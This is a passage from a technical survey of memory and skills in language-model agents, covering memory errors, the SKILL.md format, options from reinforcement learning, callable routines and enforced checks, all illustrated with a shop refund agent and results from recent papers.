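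Copied errors can multiply. The refund agent finds the note about the angry customer's late refund and grants another. If the system stores that run too, the next angry customer's request will match two precedents. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors that spread through retrieved runs from errors that the system writes into general lessons. A lesson such as "approve late refunds for upset customers" would remain even if someone deleted both runs.

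Lee and colleagues looked for this sort of damage in 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs and traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 cases the memory was wrong. In others the agent applied a sound lesson where it didn't belong, misused it or overlooked a better one. According to one false rule, a household task was over once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The run that had produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent could see only the rule.

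These figures need a control, because agents also fail by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. The three published memory methods did about as badly or worse, so ordinary variation probably accounts for much of the apparent harm from memory.

A memory can also be right when the system writes it and become wrong later. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated entry often stays just as relevant to the question, so a search keeps finding it. In Mishra and Mishra's tasks with changing facts, search by meaning returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. With GPT-4.1-mini, success rates across the three subjects ranged from 35% to 70% with search and from 75% to 100% with a memory that overwrote old values. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, scored 75% with search and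 100% with overwriting.

Overwriting works only if the system notices that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which nobody announces the change. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg, and then asks for help planning his commute. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new evidence but still gave advice based on the old situation.

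### What selection, deletion and merging repair

The accurate filter in Xiong and colleagues' experiment was idealized. It stood in for a human reviewer by comparing each run with the known correct answer, which a shop wouldn't have for a new refund request.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no reviewer, but it does need tasks whose success can be checked automatically. The system applies each lesson temporarily and stores it only if results improve on similar cases, the lesson rarely fails on borderline cases chosen to expose it, and it does little damage to cases the agent already solves. If a lesson helps but applies too widely, the system tries once to narrow the condition for using it. With this procedure, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. The rule about upset customers would probably fail the test, because the borderline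 cases would include upset customers whom the shop should refuse.

Deleting records can improve accuracy as well as save space. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When the accurate judge decided which results were poor, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for medical records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. Also deleting rarely used records let the medical agent keep its gain with 248 records instead of 1,012. When a language model was the judge, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% because it sometimes removed useful examples.

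Merging is riskier. Many systems have a model rewrite the stored lessons after each new batch of experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 built a memory from the correct solutions to 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory. Averaged over ten runs, its accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles favors the agent without memory, but it can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

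Zhang and colleagues then varied how the model could update its memory. On a related set of puzzles, accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote existing lessons and 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them. Accuracy was 76.6% when it kept the original records of past runs and no lessons. Rewriting tended to drop the conditions under which a lesson applied, and it sometimes merged lessons from unrelated puzzles.

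Better models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave four recent models full control over their own memories for 400 steps, and all four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, 58% at its peak and 48% at the end, so it kept part of its gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%.

However, rewriting did well in Mishra and Mishra's tasks, where a summary that a model rewrote after every conversation handled changed facts about as well as a memory that overwrote them. Rewriting may suit facts better than lessons about how to act. A refund amount, for example, has one current value, so keeping only the latest version loses nothing the agent needs. A lesson has conditions and exceptions that a shorter version can easily leave out.

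Keeping the source of each lesson avoids some of this loss. In WikiTrace, every lesson links to the run it came from, and the agent can open that run when a lesson is unclear or contradicts another. Removing the links but keeping the same lessons lowered the average score by 3.2 points. It also raised the failure rate on tasks the agent had usually solved without memory from 4.5% to 6.5%.

### How much of Premise 2 survives

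A defender of memory can reply that a well-managed system limits its size, checks what it stores and forgets what it no longer needs. This reply is right about growth. Xiong and colleagues kept the medical agent's store at its original size of 100 records, and with careful selection and deletion the agent still did much better than with a store that never changed. Unlimited growth is a fault of particular systems, though probably a common one. *Always-On Agents* found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or discarding it.

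Limiting an agent's memory can make it less accurate, though. In the tests of *Supersede* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions about changed facts correctly when it had the whole conversation, and 77% when it had to rely on a memory of limited size. When the conversation grew 24 times longer and the memory stayed at 300 characters, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%, and it was still 28% when the memory grew in proportion to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same difficulty, because the original records that worked best in their tests are also the kind of memory that grows fastest. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that external memory only relocates the old conflict between preserving knowledge and updating it.

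Premise 2 is therefore wrong about storage, but the model still chooses the next action, even with an accurate, current and well-chosen entry. Any memory can contain bad entries, and good management can make them rarer and shorter-lived but can't rule them out. A fairer version of Premise 2 would be that memory helps an agent adapt when earlier runs contain something it needs, that its size and errors depend on management, and that it cannot guarantee what the agent does next.

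## What counts as a skill

Researchers use the word "skill" for quite different things, so whether the gift-card rule from the blender episode is a skill depends on the definition. Li (2026) surveys 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and distinguishes six meanings: executable programs, short lessons in plain language, folders built around a SKILL.md file, changes to a model's weights, stored records of past runs, and labels for what an agent can do. Li counts the first four as skills and treats records and labels as borderline.

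### The four-part definition

Jiang and colleagues give the most exact definition of a skill, *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*), where *C* is an applicability condition, *π* a policy, *T* a termination condition and *R* a callable interface.

The applicability condition, *C*, takes the agent's observations and current goal, and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it doesn't. For the refund skill, *C* should be 1 when a customer wants money back for something they paid for, and 0 for the woman whose brother bought the coffee machine. A procedure without an applicability condition can still work, but someone else has to decide when to use it.

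The policy *π* takes the latest observation and the history of the run and returns the next step. This can be a single action, such as issuing the payment after a positive policy check, or a call to another skill, such as one for vouchers. Jiang and colleagues leave open what the policy consists of, so it can be written instructions, a program, a trained controller or a mixture. Without *π*, the skill would have a label but nothing for the agent to carry out.

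*T* returns 1 when the skill is over, whether or not it succeeded. The refund skill is over when the agent has recorded the payment or the policy check has ruled out a refund. Suppose a larger skill for handling product returns calls the refund skill and then emails the customer a receipt. Without *T*, the agent can't tell when to send the email, which is why Jiang and colleagues say that skills without a termination condition can't be combined.

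The interface, *R*, consists of a name, parameters and return values. For a refund, these might be "refund_order", an order number, and either the amount refunded or a reason for refusing. Without *R*, the agent may still be able to make a refund, but no other program or skill can invoke that ability.

Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* by Zhou and colleagues, divides a skill into three parts: a main instruction document, supporting resources and applicability conditions. The survey by Badhe and colleagues lists six: an activation condition, instructions, constraints, tools, a policy and intended effects. All three definitions include a condition for use and a procedure, but only the four-part definition from Jiang and colleagues has separate parts for how a skill stops and how it is called. That definition describes something a program could call, while the three-part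 one is closer to the files people write.

### Options in reinforcement learning

The four-part definition extends an older idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action with three components, ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩. The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the option can start. The policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the termination condition *β* gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

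To run an option, the agent draws an action from *π* and observes the resulting state. The option then ends with the probability *β* assigns to that state. Otherwise, the agent draws another action. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

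*C* corresponds to *I*, and *T* to *β*. Jiang and colleagues' policy and termination condition also depend on the history of the run. Sutton and colleagues similarly allowed a more general type of option to depend on everything that has happened since it started, so it can stop after a fixed time.

An agent can run one option after another only if the first ends in a state within the second's initiation set. This restriction would be very useful to the shop. Suppose the policy check and the payment are two options, and the payment can start only in states where the check has approved the refund. An agent that can act only through these options cannot pay before the check approves the refund, even if it chooses badly.

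An option has no interface, though. A higher-level policy selects it by giving it a probability, and the option reads whatever it needs from the current state. A skill's interface lets a model or program request it by name, pass it input such as an order number, and use the result. Li adds that people can also inspect a skill, edit it after deployment and share it between agents, features that research on options usually left out.

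### The SKILL.md format

Most skills that people now share are much less formal. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard that grew out of Anthropic's format, requires a skill's SKILL.md file to start with a header containing a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it, and the specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor one. The instructions follow in ordinary text and can take any form.

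The agent doesn't read all of this at once. With progressive disclosure, the model sees only names and descriptions at first, and the rest when it asks for it. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers of harnesses, describes the process in detail. For the refund skill it would go like this:

1. When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders for SKILL.md files and reads their headers. It skips any skill without a description. If a project and a user both have a skill called "refund", the project's version normally takes precedence.
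2. The harness puts the names and descriptions into the model's context, along with a short instruction to load a skill when a task matches its description. Each entry takes about 50 to 100 tokens.
3. A customer asks for a refund. The model compares the request with the descriptions and asks for the refund skill, either by opening its file or by calling a special tool.
4. The harness adds the full instructions to the context. The recommended maximum is 5,000 tokens.
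5. The model follows the instructions. If the customer paid with a voucher, it opens the reference file on vouchers. To make the payment, it runs the script, whose code doesn't have to enter the context at all.

With twenty skills installed, the catalog takes up 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, while loading all twenty sets of instructions could take up 100,000. Supporting files can be longer still, because the model opens only the ones it needs. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF files keeps its instructions for filling out forms in a separate document, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill out.

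In step 3, most harnesses rely on the model's judgment instead of matching keywords. Users can usually also start a skill directly by typing its name as a command. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench*, a benchmark for skills, that the harness still influences the model's choice by determining which folders to search, how to present the descriptions and how many fit in the context.

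### What the format leaves to the model

The specification covers only some of what the four-part definition requires:

| Part of the definition | In an option | In a SKILL.md folder |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition | Set of states | Sentence in the description |
| Policy | Probability of each action | Instructions, and scripts if there are any |
| Termination condition | Probability of ending in each state | No field; perhaps a sentence in the instructions |
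| Callable interface | None | Name; no fields for parameters or return values |

A function returns the same output for the same inputs, but a model has to interpret a sentence each time. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for skill writers, calls the choice of a skill probabilistic and notes that "no compiler or type system" confirms that the right one has started. A description such as "use this when a customer asks for a refund" also fits the woman with the coffee machine. The skill's writer could add "only if the customer paid for the order", but the model would still have to notice that the names differ.

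The end of a skill is even less definite. None of the five steps above ends it, and its instructions normally stay in the context once loaded. The guide advises harness developers to protect these instructions when the harness shortens a long conversation, because an agent that loses them carries on without any visible error. Some harnesses can run a skill in a separate session that returns a summary to the main conversation. This gives the skill a clear end and a kind of return value, but the guide describes it as an optional, advanced feature.

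A folder can satisfy the specification without containing a procedure. The shortest valid example has only a name and a description, so it lacks *π* and Jiang and colleagues would call it metadata. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) liked how small the specification was but also found it "quite heavily under-specified".

Skill authors can supply some of the missing parts in code. A refund script can require an order number, return an amount or an error, and run only with an approved policy check. That step then has a real interface, a definite end, and a condition that doesn't depend on how the model reads the instructions. A harness can also check permissions. Badhe and colleagues' definition allows a skill to start only if the agent may currently use every tool the skill needs. The SKILL.md format has an experimental field for listing pre-approved tools, but support for it varies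 between harnesses.

### Skills and their neighbors

Jiang and colleagues compare a tool to a system call, a program's basic request to the operating system, and a skill to a library routine that combines such calls. In Sutton and colleagues' options framework, this difference is one of degree, because a single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

A plan is the outline an agent writes for one request, such as "find the order, ask which part was paid by voucher, and refund the rest." The agent normally discards the plan afterwards. If someone generalized the plan and saved it with a condition for use, it would become a skill.

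A prompt template is text with gaps to fill, such as a standard reply with spaces for a customer's name and order number. A skill may include a template, but a template alone has no condition for use, no stopping point and nothing for the agent to call. Whether a text counts as a skill also depends on how the system loads it. Badhe and colleagues count a procedure for revising a particular type of web component as a skill if it enters the context only when the agent encounters such code, but they exclude a standing instruction to format every answer the same way.

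In a workflow, program code usually determines when to start and which step comes next. A skill differs from an episodic memory in that it stores a procedure rather than an episode. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) considers this distinction useful for designing agents, even though research on human memory suggests that one gradually turns into the other.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the refund skill has a one-line instruction to run a script with the order number, and the script does all four steps. This is a skill under Jiang and colleagues' comparison because the script combines several operations. Badhe and colleagues would probably agree. They count a web search as a tool, but a program that runs the search, checks for errors and falls back on archived pages as a skill. Under Li's test, the same function is a tool if someone supplies it and a skill if the agent proposes,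 revises and maintains it. A handwritten refund script that the agent only calls would be closer to a tool. Li's test suits a survey of libraries that change over time, but it makes the answer depend on the script's history rather than on what happens during a refund. For questions about reliability, it matters more that the model decides whether to start the script and code controls every later step.

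After paying too early, the agent saves the note "next time check the policy first". The note contains a fragment of a procedure, but it doesn't specify which tasks it applies to, when the procedure ends or how to call it, so it is a memory under the four-part definition. Li's survey is less clear. It counts a stored record of a run as a skill only if the record has an interface, but it also counts short lessons that the system inserts into the context, and this note is one of those.

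Someone could also make the note a valid skill by putting it in a SKILL.md file with the name "refund-order" and the description "Use when a customer asks for a refund". The agent could then find the note by its description, and people could review or share it. Once the note is in the context, however, the model reads the same words as before and can disregard them just as easily.

Suppose a programmer lets the agent run the whole refund workflow with a single call. Badhe and colleagues count a fixed sequence of steps as a skill if the system stores it outside the agent's main program and retrieves it when needed. If the sequence's description is always in the context as one of the agent's standard operations, it looks more like a tool. It is a workflow in either case, because code chooses the steps once it has started.

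The single call still guarantees that payment follows the policy check, but only for refunds that go through it and not through the ordinary payment tool. In return, the agent can notice the problem with the coffee machine before it calls anything. Jiang and colleagues separately define workflow enforcement, where the software that controls the agent, not the skill, forces it through a sequence.

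### The objection that skills are memory

Some researchers would say that skills are a kind of memory, so Premise 5 compares them with a category they already belong to. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) counts procedures as one part of an agent's long-term memory, alongside episodes and facts. It gives Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that keeps a library of skills in code, as an example of an agent that retrieves procedures. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe skills as procedural memory.

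The classification is reasonable, but procedural memory is too broad a category to help much in judging a skill's reliability. In the 2023 framework it includes the model's weights and all of the agent's code, even the code that decides what to do next. A fixed workflow is therefore procedural memory too. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses the same framework and finds procedural memory scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and workflow scripts. If all of these are memory, calling a skill a memory doesn't show that it has the weaknesses of a retrieved note.

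According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), when procedural memory takes the form of skills, people can read and version a procedure that was private to one agent, and use it with other agents and models. This makes errors easier to find and correct. In a shop, for example, a manager could review the refund skill before any agent uses it. But these advantages do not by themselves affect what a model does with the text.

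Ding and colleagues' survey of continuously running agents also puts skills under memory but distinguishes them more strongly from facts. They write that a recalled fact is evidence for the model to weigh, while a recalled skill is "a callable action" that can do damage through the agent's tools. This is true of a refund script but not obviously true of written instructions, which the model also has to weigh, and their category of skills includes reflections that an agent has written about its failures.

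Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, stores an agent's memory as a skill, in a folder in the SKILL.md format. The skill's description, which is always in the context, contains the most important reminders. The main file contains an index and rules for maintaining the memory, and reference files contain the detailed lessons. The agent reads all of this by progressive disclosure, so it needs no separate search system.

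The system adds records of past events to a history and never overwrites them, but it replaces a procedure with a better version and then checks it again. If the shop changes its return period, the refund skill should contain only the new period, but the record of a refund in March should still show the period that applied then. Kang admits that the system doesn't yet control all its writing in this way. Only one of the four ways it can change its stored knowledge goes through the log that compares each change with its results.

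Kang calls the match between memory and skills true by construction, since the system was designed to produce it. The match shows that one format can hold both, which is expected because the format doesn't restrict its contents. The experiments are small. Kang picked one task because an agent had failed it in all 6 earlier runs without a lesson about it. Given the lesson, the agent failed in none of 8 runs with one wording and in 1 of 8 with another. In another test, it failed in none of 8 runs when it had only the skill's description and in 1 of 8 when it had the whole skill. The short description was apparently enough on this task, so the skill was working much like a stored note.

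The overlap also complicates experiments. Dong and colleagues argue that a study can't credit an improvement to skills if the agent may also have remembered an earlier run. Claude Code, for example, can save its own notes and reload them in later sessions. Their benchmark will therefore test agents with no skill, with a skill a person has picked, and with a whole library to choose from, each with memory off and on. They published this design in November 2026, before they had any results.

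### One kind of package, many positions

*Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places memory, skills and rules on a single scale. According to *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), the three differ on this scale only in how far they compress experience. Raw records of runs compress it least, skills in plain language more, and rules stored in a model's parameters most.

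That scale doesn't measure how much the model is free to decide. A one-sentence note and a long refund script could both come from the same fifty refunds. The note compresses them far more, but it leaves nearly every decision to the model, while the script leaves almost none. "Middle layer" in Premise 5 is about this second quantity, and the forms of the refund procedure can be arranged by who makes each decision:

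| Form | Who starts it | Who chooses the next step | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Model | Model | Model |
| Note from memory | Usually a search | Model, with advice | Model |
| Skill with text only | Model | Model, reading written steps | Model |
| Skill with text and a payment script | Model | Model, except inside the script | Model |
| Skill with one fixed script | Model | Code | Code |
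| Fixed workflow | Code | Code | Code |

Skills can reasonably be treated as a distinct category. Each is a named package with a description, and the model can usually choose whether to open it. This choice distinguishes a skill from a workflow that starts automatically, and it explains how an agent with a skill library might handle cases that no programmer foresaw.

However, "skill" covers a wide range between memory and workflows. A text-only skill is close to a note from memory, and the two may contain the same sentence. A skill with one fixed script is close to a workflow and has the same guarantees once it starts. The SKILL.md format allows both, and one library can contain both, so Premise 5 can be true of some skills in a library and false of others.

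A single figure for how much "skills" help an agent averages over very different things unless the study reports what the skills contained. The paper on Dong and colleagues' benchmark, for example, describes each skill only by its purpose, without its instructions or scripts, and several of the skills belong to outside collaborators.

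## How a skill narrows what the model does

Under Premise 3, a skill limits what the model generates, but the model still decides when to use the skill. A skill can limit generation in four ways, which differ greatly in strength. Instructions make some actions more likely. A callable routine replaces several decisions with one. A check stops the run until a condition holds. A compiled program controls the order of the steps and calls the model only for certain judgments.

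The table shows what happens under each when the refund agent is about to pay before it has checked the policy.

| Mechanism | In the refund skill | Can the agent pay too early? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Check the policy before you pay" | Yes, though it becomes less likely |
| Callable routine | A script that checks, pays and records | Not inside the script, but it can use the ordinary payment tool |
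| Check | Code that rejects any payment without an approved policy check | No, if the code covers every way of paying |
| Compiled program | A program that runs all the steps and asks the model whether "broken" counts as damage | No, because the model never chooses when to pay |

Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends matching the amount of freedom a skill gives the model to the task. Plain instructions suit tasks that allow several approaches, scripts with adjustable parameters suit tasks with a preferred pattern, and a fixed script suits fragile operations that need an exact order. For a database migration, for example, the skill includes an instruction to run one command without changing it. That instruction is still text, so the model could disregard it.

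### Instructions make some actions likelier

A language model turns its input into probabilities for what comes next, and the text of a skill changes those probabilities. Suppose the refund agent pays before checking the policy in 20% of runs without a skill and in 1% of runs with one. With the skill, a shop with 10,000 refunds a year would still make about 100 early payments. A payment tool that rejects every call without an approved policy check would prevent all of them.

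In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents follow real skills. They collected 79 skills, mostly from public repositories, wrote 177 tasks for them, and scored the trajectories of eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Agents that had opened the right skill met between 30% and 64% of its requirements and respected between 46% and 72% of its prohibitions, depending on the model and harness.

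These figures probably understate how much of a whole skill the agents followed, because Han and colleagues dropped any requirement that a strong model would meet without the skill. In Claude Code, four of the models often failed to open the skill. According to the published averages, they met 37% to 38% of the requirements when they didn't open it and 58% to 64% when they did. The comparison is rough, and the two groups of runs covered different tasks, but it suggests that reading the skill prevented only about a third of the violations.

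Han and colleagues repeated the Codex runs with the full skill in the context from the start. More agents then used the skill, but those that would have used it anyway followed it about as well as before, so seeing the text too late was not why the models were failing. Agents did best on skills for processing files and handling data, which name a particular tool or format, and worse on skills for open-ended planning.

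*SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) describes two typical failures with a skill for analyzing economic data. The skill's procedure starts by converting quarterly and annual figures to the same frequency. An agent that had done this correctly sometimes skipped it when given the identical task again. In another run, Lu and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, and the agent set a smoothing parameter to 100, the value for annual data, although the skill specified 1,600 for quarterly data. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which Claude did not exclude test accounts from a sales report even though the skill mentioned the rule.

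Following only part of a skill may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that used a skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. When an agent scored below about 0.5 on their combined measure of skill use, it completed less of the task than it did without skills. They suggest that such an agent commits to the skill's tools or format but doesn't carry the procedure through. A refund skill might begin by freezing the order, and an agent that does this and forgets the rest leaves the customer worse off. Unrelated failures could explain some of the pattern, because they would lower both the skill-use score and task completion.

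### Routines replace several decisions with one

An agent that chooses among ten options at each of twelve steps can produce 10¹² different sequences. If it instead makes three calls, each to one of 30 routines, it can produce only 30³ = 27,000.

Research on automated planning has used this idea for decades. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) gives the general formula for how many action sequences a planner faces. A planner with *A* possible actions and *H* steps faces *A*ᴴ sequences, but if it uses *B* ready-made sequences of length *L* instead, it faces *B* to the power *H*/*L*. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) credits a 1987 paper by Korf with showing that carefully chosen sequences can shrink the search exponentially.

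The reduction from a trillion sequences to 27,000 overstates the benefit for a language model. A planner may have to search through the sequences, but a model that gets 97% of its steps right already gives nearly all of them very low probability. The smaller set also helps only if it contains a sequence that solves the task. If the agent keeps its ordinary tools alongside the routines, all trillion sequences are still possible.

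Ready-made sequences can even make a planner worse. The planner in *Marvin* (2011) learns such sequences as it works, and it did worse with them on FreeCell, a card game in which a player often can't move a card back. An unnecessary move inside a sequence could lead to a dead end. Similarly, a shop may not be able to get back money it has refunded.

The chance of success is a better measure of the benefit. Suppose each of the three calls replaces four steps. Let *q* be the chance that the model chooses the right routine with the right inputs, and *r* the chance that the routine then runs correctly. If these events are independent and any failure ruins the run, the agent succeeds with probability (*qr*)³. With *q* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.99, this is about 0.83, compared with about 0.69 for twelve free steps, each with 97% accuracy.

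The routines are better when *qr* is greater than 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, which is the chance that the model gets four steps right by itself. With *r* = 0.99, the advantage disappears when *q* falls to about 0.89. Longer routines remain better at lower values of *q*. If one call replaced all twelve steps, the agent would do better with it even if it chose correctly only 71% of the time.

The more accurate the model is at single steps, the higher *q* has to be for the four-step routines to help. At 99% accuracy, *q* has to be above 0.97. Above about 99.75%, the routines make the model worse even if it always chooses correctly, because they fail 1% of the time themselves.

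The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for single steps, since a model that misunderstands the customer may choose all three routines wrongly. The formula also leaves out repairs. A free agent that catches and fixes half of its wrong steps succeeds about 83% of the time, the same as the agent with routines. The agent with routines can make repairs too, but it usually sees a result only after the routine has finished, when the money may already have gone to the wrong person.

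*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested callable routines built from records of successful runs. A model rewrote each run as a program, split it into subgoals, and grouped subgoals with the same structure. For each common group, it wrote a Python function with inputs, a return value and conditions for use. The system kept only functions that worked on tasks set aside for testing. In household tasks, one recurring pattern is to go from place to place, open anything that opens, and take the object once it turns up. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a function for this pattern reacts to what the agent finds, so one call can cover a search of any length.

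Guo and colleagues compared SKILL-DISCO with ASI, a method that creates routines from one run at a time. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, and WebArena consists of tasks on realistic websites.

| Test | Method | Routines in library | Single actions replaced per call | Calls with execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | ASI | 110 | 0.2 | 75.3% |
| | SKILL-DISCO | 5 | 5.6 | 0.0% |
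| WebArena | ASI | 146 | 2.5 | 33.9% |
| | SKILL-DISCO | 20 | 2.8 | 21.5% |

An execution error means that the call failed, so these rates are evidence about *r* and not about *q*. For example, a search routine can run without an error while looking for the wrong object.

With GPT-4o, adding the SKILL-DISCO routines raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 82.0% to 92.4% for an agent that chose one action at a time, and from 96.3% to 99.3% for an agent that wrote code. On WebArena, the one-action agent rose from 23.9% to 29.1% and the code-writing agent from 20.0% to 22.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, rose from 54.5% to 98.5% on ALFWorld when it used the routines GPT-4o had written. This larger gain makes sense, because a model that often gets single steps wrong can benefit most from making fewer decisions.

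The agents could still take their ordinary actions, so a routine narrowed their behavior only when they chose to call it. On average, they called routines in 2.6 of 3.2 turns on ALFWorld, but in only 1.0 of 5.1 turns on WebArena.

Guo and colleagues tested two variations of their system on ALFWorld that help explain the gains. When they skipped the grouping and made routines from individual runs, they produced 43 routines, and success fell to 53.0%, far below the 96.3% that the same agent achieved with no routines. They attribute this to overlapping routines, which made the right one harder to choose. A low *q* can evidently reduce success sharply. When they kept the grouped procedures but gave them to the agent as text, success was 97.0%, only three tasks out of 134 below the full system. On these tasks, having a few good procedures mattered much more than putting them into code.

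### Checks that stop the run

A skill's text can include checks. Anthropic recommends telling the model to run a validator, fix any errors, and continue only once validation passes. The model still decides whether to run the validator and whether to respect the result, so a check like this restricts the model only if other software enforces it.

In Claude Code, developers can enforce checks with hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points, such as before a tool call. If a hook that runs before a tool call exits with code 2, the harness cancels the call and gives the model the reason. Anthropic says hooks ensure that certain actions happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A refund hook could look up the order and cancel any payment that had no approved policy check.

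The hook has to cover every way the model can take the action. For example, a hook on the file-editing tools doesn't run when the model changes a file through a shell command. If a hook crashes with an exit code other than the one that blocks the action, the action normally goes ahead. Anthropic also warns that the filter deciding which commands trigger a hook is best-effort, and recommends the separate permission system for firm bans.

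Blocking a wrong action can prevent harm, but it doesn't finish the task. Suppose checks catch every wrong step in the twelve-step refund, and the agent never recovers from a rejection. The agent still succeeds in only 69% of runs, but the other 31% end without a wrong payment. The shop benefits, but a benchmark that counts only successes would show no improvement.

Lu and colleagues' SkillSentry enforces the order of steps in an ordinary skill. A model extracts the steps and their dependencies from the skill's text. It also uses successful and failed runs to identify which tool calls belong to each step and which calls tend to accompany failure. During a new run, a program tracks the completed steps. It rejects a call if the prerequisites for that call's step are missing, and it makes the agent continue if the agent tries to finish too early. At the start of each step, the agent also receives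 advice based on earlier runs.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 15 skills with Claude Code and Codex, using two models in each. They included only skills with which every combination of agent and model had succeeded at least once, so the test measured reliability rather than new abilities. Average success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and token use rose by 8.7%. The variation in success rates between repeated evaluations fell by 41%, though some of that fall is expected because a rate close to 100% has less room to vary.

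The checks seem to have contributed less than the advice. When Lu and colleagues removed the advice and kept the checks, success averaged 65.3% across the four combinations, less than three percentage points above agents without SkillSentry. When they put all the guidance into the prompt at the start instead of delivering it step by step, success was 73.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from better instructions, written with knowledge of which earlier runs had failed.

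SkillSentry's checks are also fairly lenient. It rejects a call associated with past failures only the first time, and lets it through if the model tries again. If a checker crashes, the action goes ahead. This avoids blocking valid approaches that the system hasn't seen before, but a shop would probably want its payment check to refuse the payment when in doubt.

El Hattami and colleagues use checks in SKILL.nb to decide how much freedom the model gets. SKILL.nb stores each procedure as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Each step has a short statement of its purpose, written instructions and, if earlier runs support it, code. One check runs before the step and another runs after it. The checks examine what is visible in the browser, so they don't depend on the model's own report.

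One notebook creates a merge request on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A merge request is a proposal to combine two versions of a project's code. Its first step opens the right page:

1. The check before the step confirms that the project's name is complete and that no sign-in link is visible.
2. The code goes to the page for new merge requests.
3. The check after the step confirms that the address is correct and that the page has controls for choosing the two versions.
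4. If the code can't satisfy the checks, perhaps because GitLab has changed its layout, the agent follows the written procedure instead. If that fails too, it works from the statement of purpose alone.

In one example, the browser was still on the project's main page after this first step, so the check stopped the run with an error before later steps could try to fill in a form that wasn't on the page. Each fallback leaves more to the model, but the result still has to pass the same checks. If nothing passes within the allowed number of attempts, the task remains unsolved.

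SKILL.nb completed 53.7% of tasks on the web benchmark, 3.9 points more than the best of three comparison methods. When each method was re-run on tasks it had already solved, SKILL.nb solved 91.7% of them again, and the next-best method solved 76.2%. El Hattami and colleagues also tested the system on 258 hard tasks with parts of it removed. A regression here is an update that breaks something that used to work.

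| Version | Success | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Text only | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Code only | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| No checks | 32.6% | 18.6% |

Combining text and code worked better than using either alone. The three reduced versions solved between 80 and 86 tasks, too close to rank, but the checks clearly affected regressions.

The fallback was useful when the website changed. El Hattami and colleagues took notebooks created on GitLab 15 and used them on GitLab 18. The agent succeeded on 61.7% of tasks, about the same as the 61.1% it achieved starting from nothing on the new version. Two methods that reuse experience as text did 11 and 14 points worse with their old memories than without them. Judging from the runs, those memories seemed to still contain details of the old pages, such as button identifiers.

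Like a workflow, a check covers only the problems its author thought of. Checks also make a skill harder to write. Anyone who can describe a procedure in plain language can write a SKILL.md file. *Formal Skill* (2026) proposes a format with enforced checks built in, but acknowledges that people writing skills in it have to supply data formats, working code and sometimes rules for moving between states.

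### Compiling a skill into a program

In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) try to keep the plain-language skill and generate the code from it. Their compiler, also called SIGIL, translates the skill into a harness that decides which step comes next and calls a model only where the skill leaves something to judgment.

Their main example is a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. The skill prohibits sending protected health information to an outside company until someone has established that the company has the required agreement for handling such data. SIGIL compiles a skill in four stages:

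1. **Extracting the requirements.** A model reads the skill and its supporting files and lists what they require, allow and prohibit. For each item, it records the source passage and the conditions under which the item applies. Another model call compares the list with the skill and looks for omissions, which the system then tries to fill.
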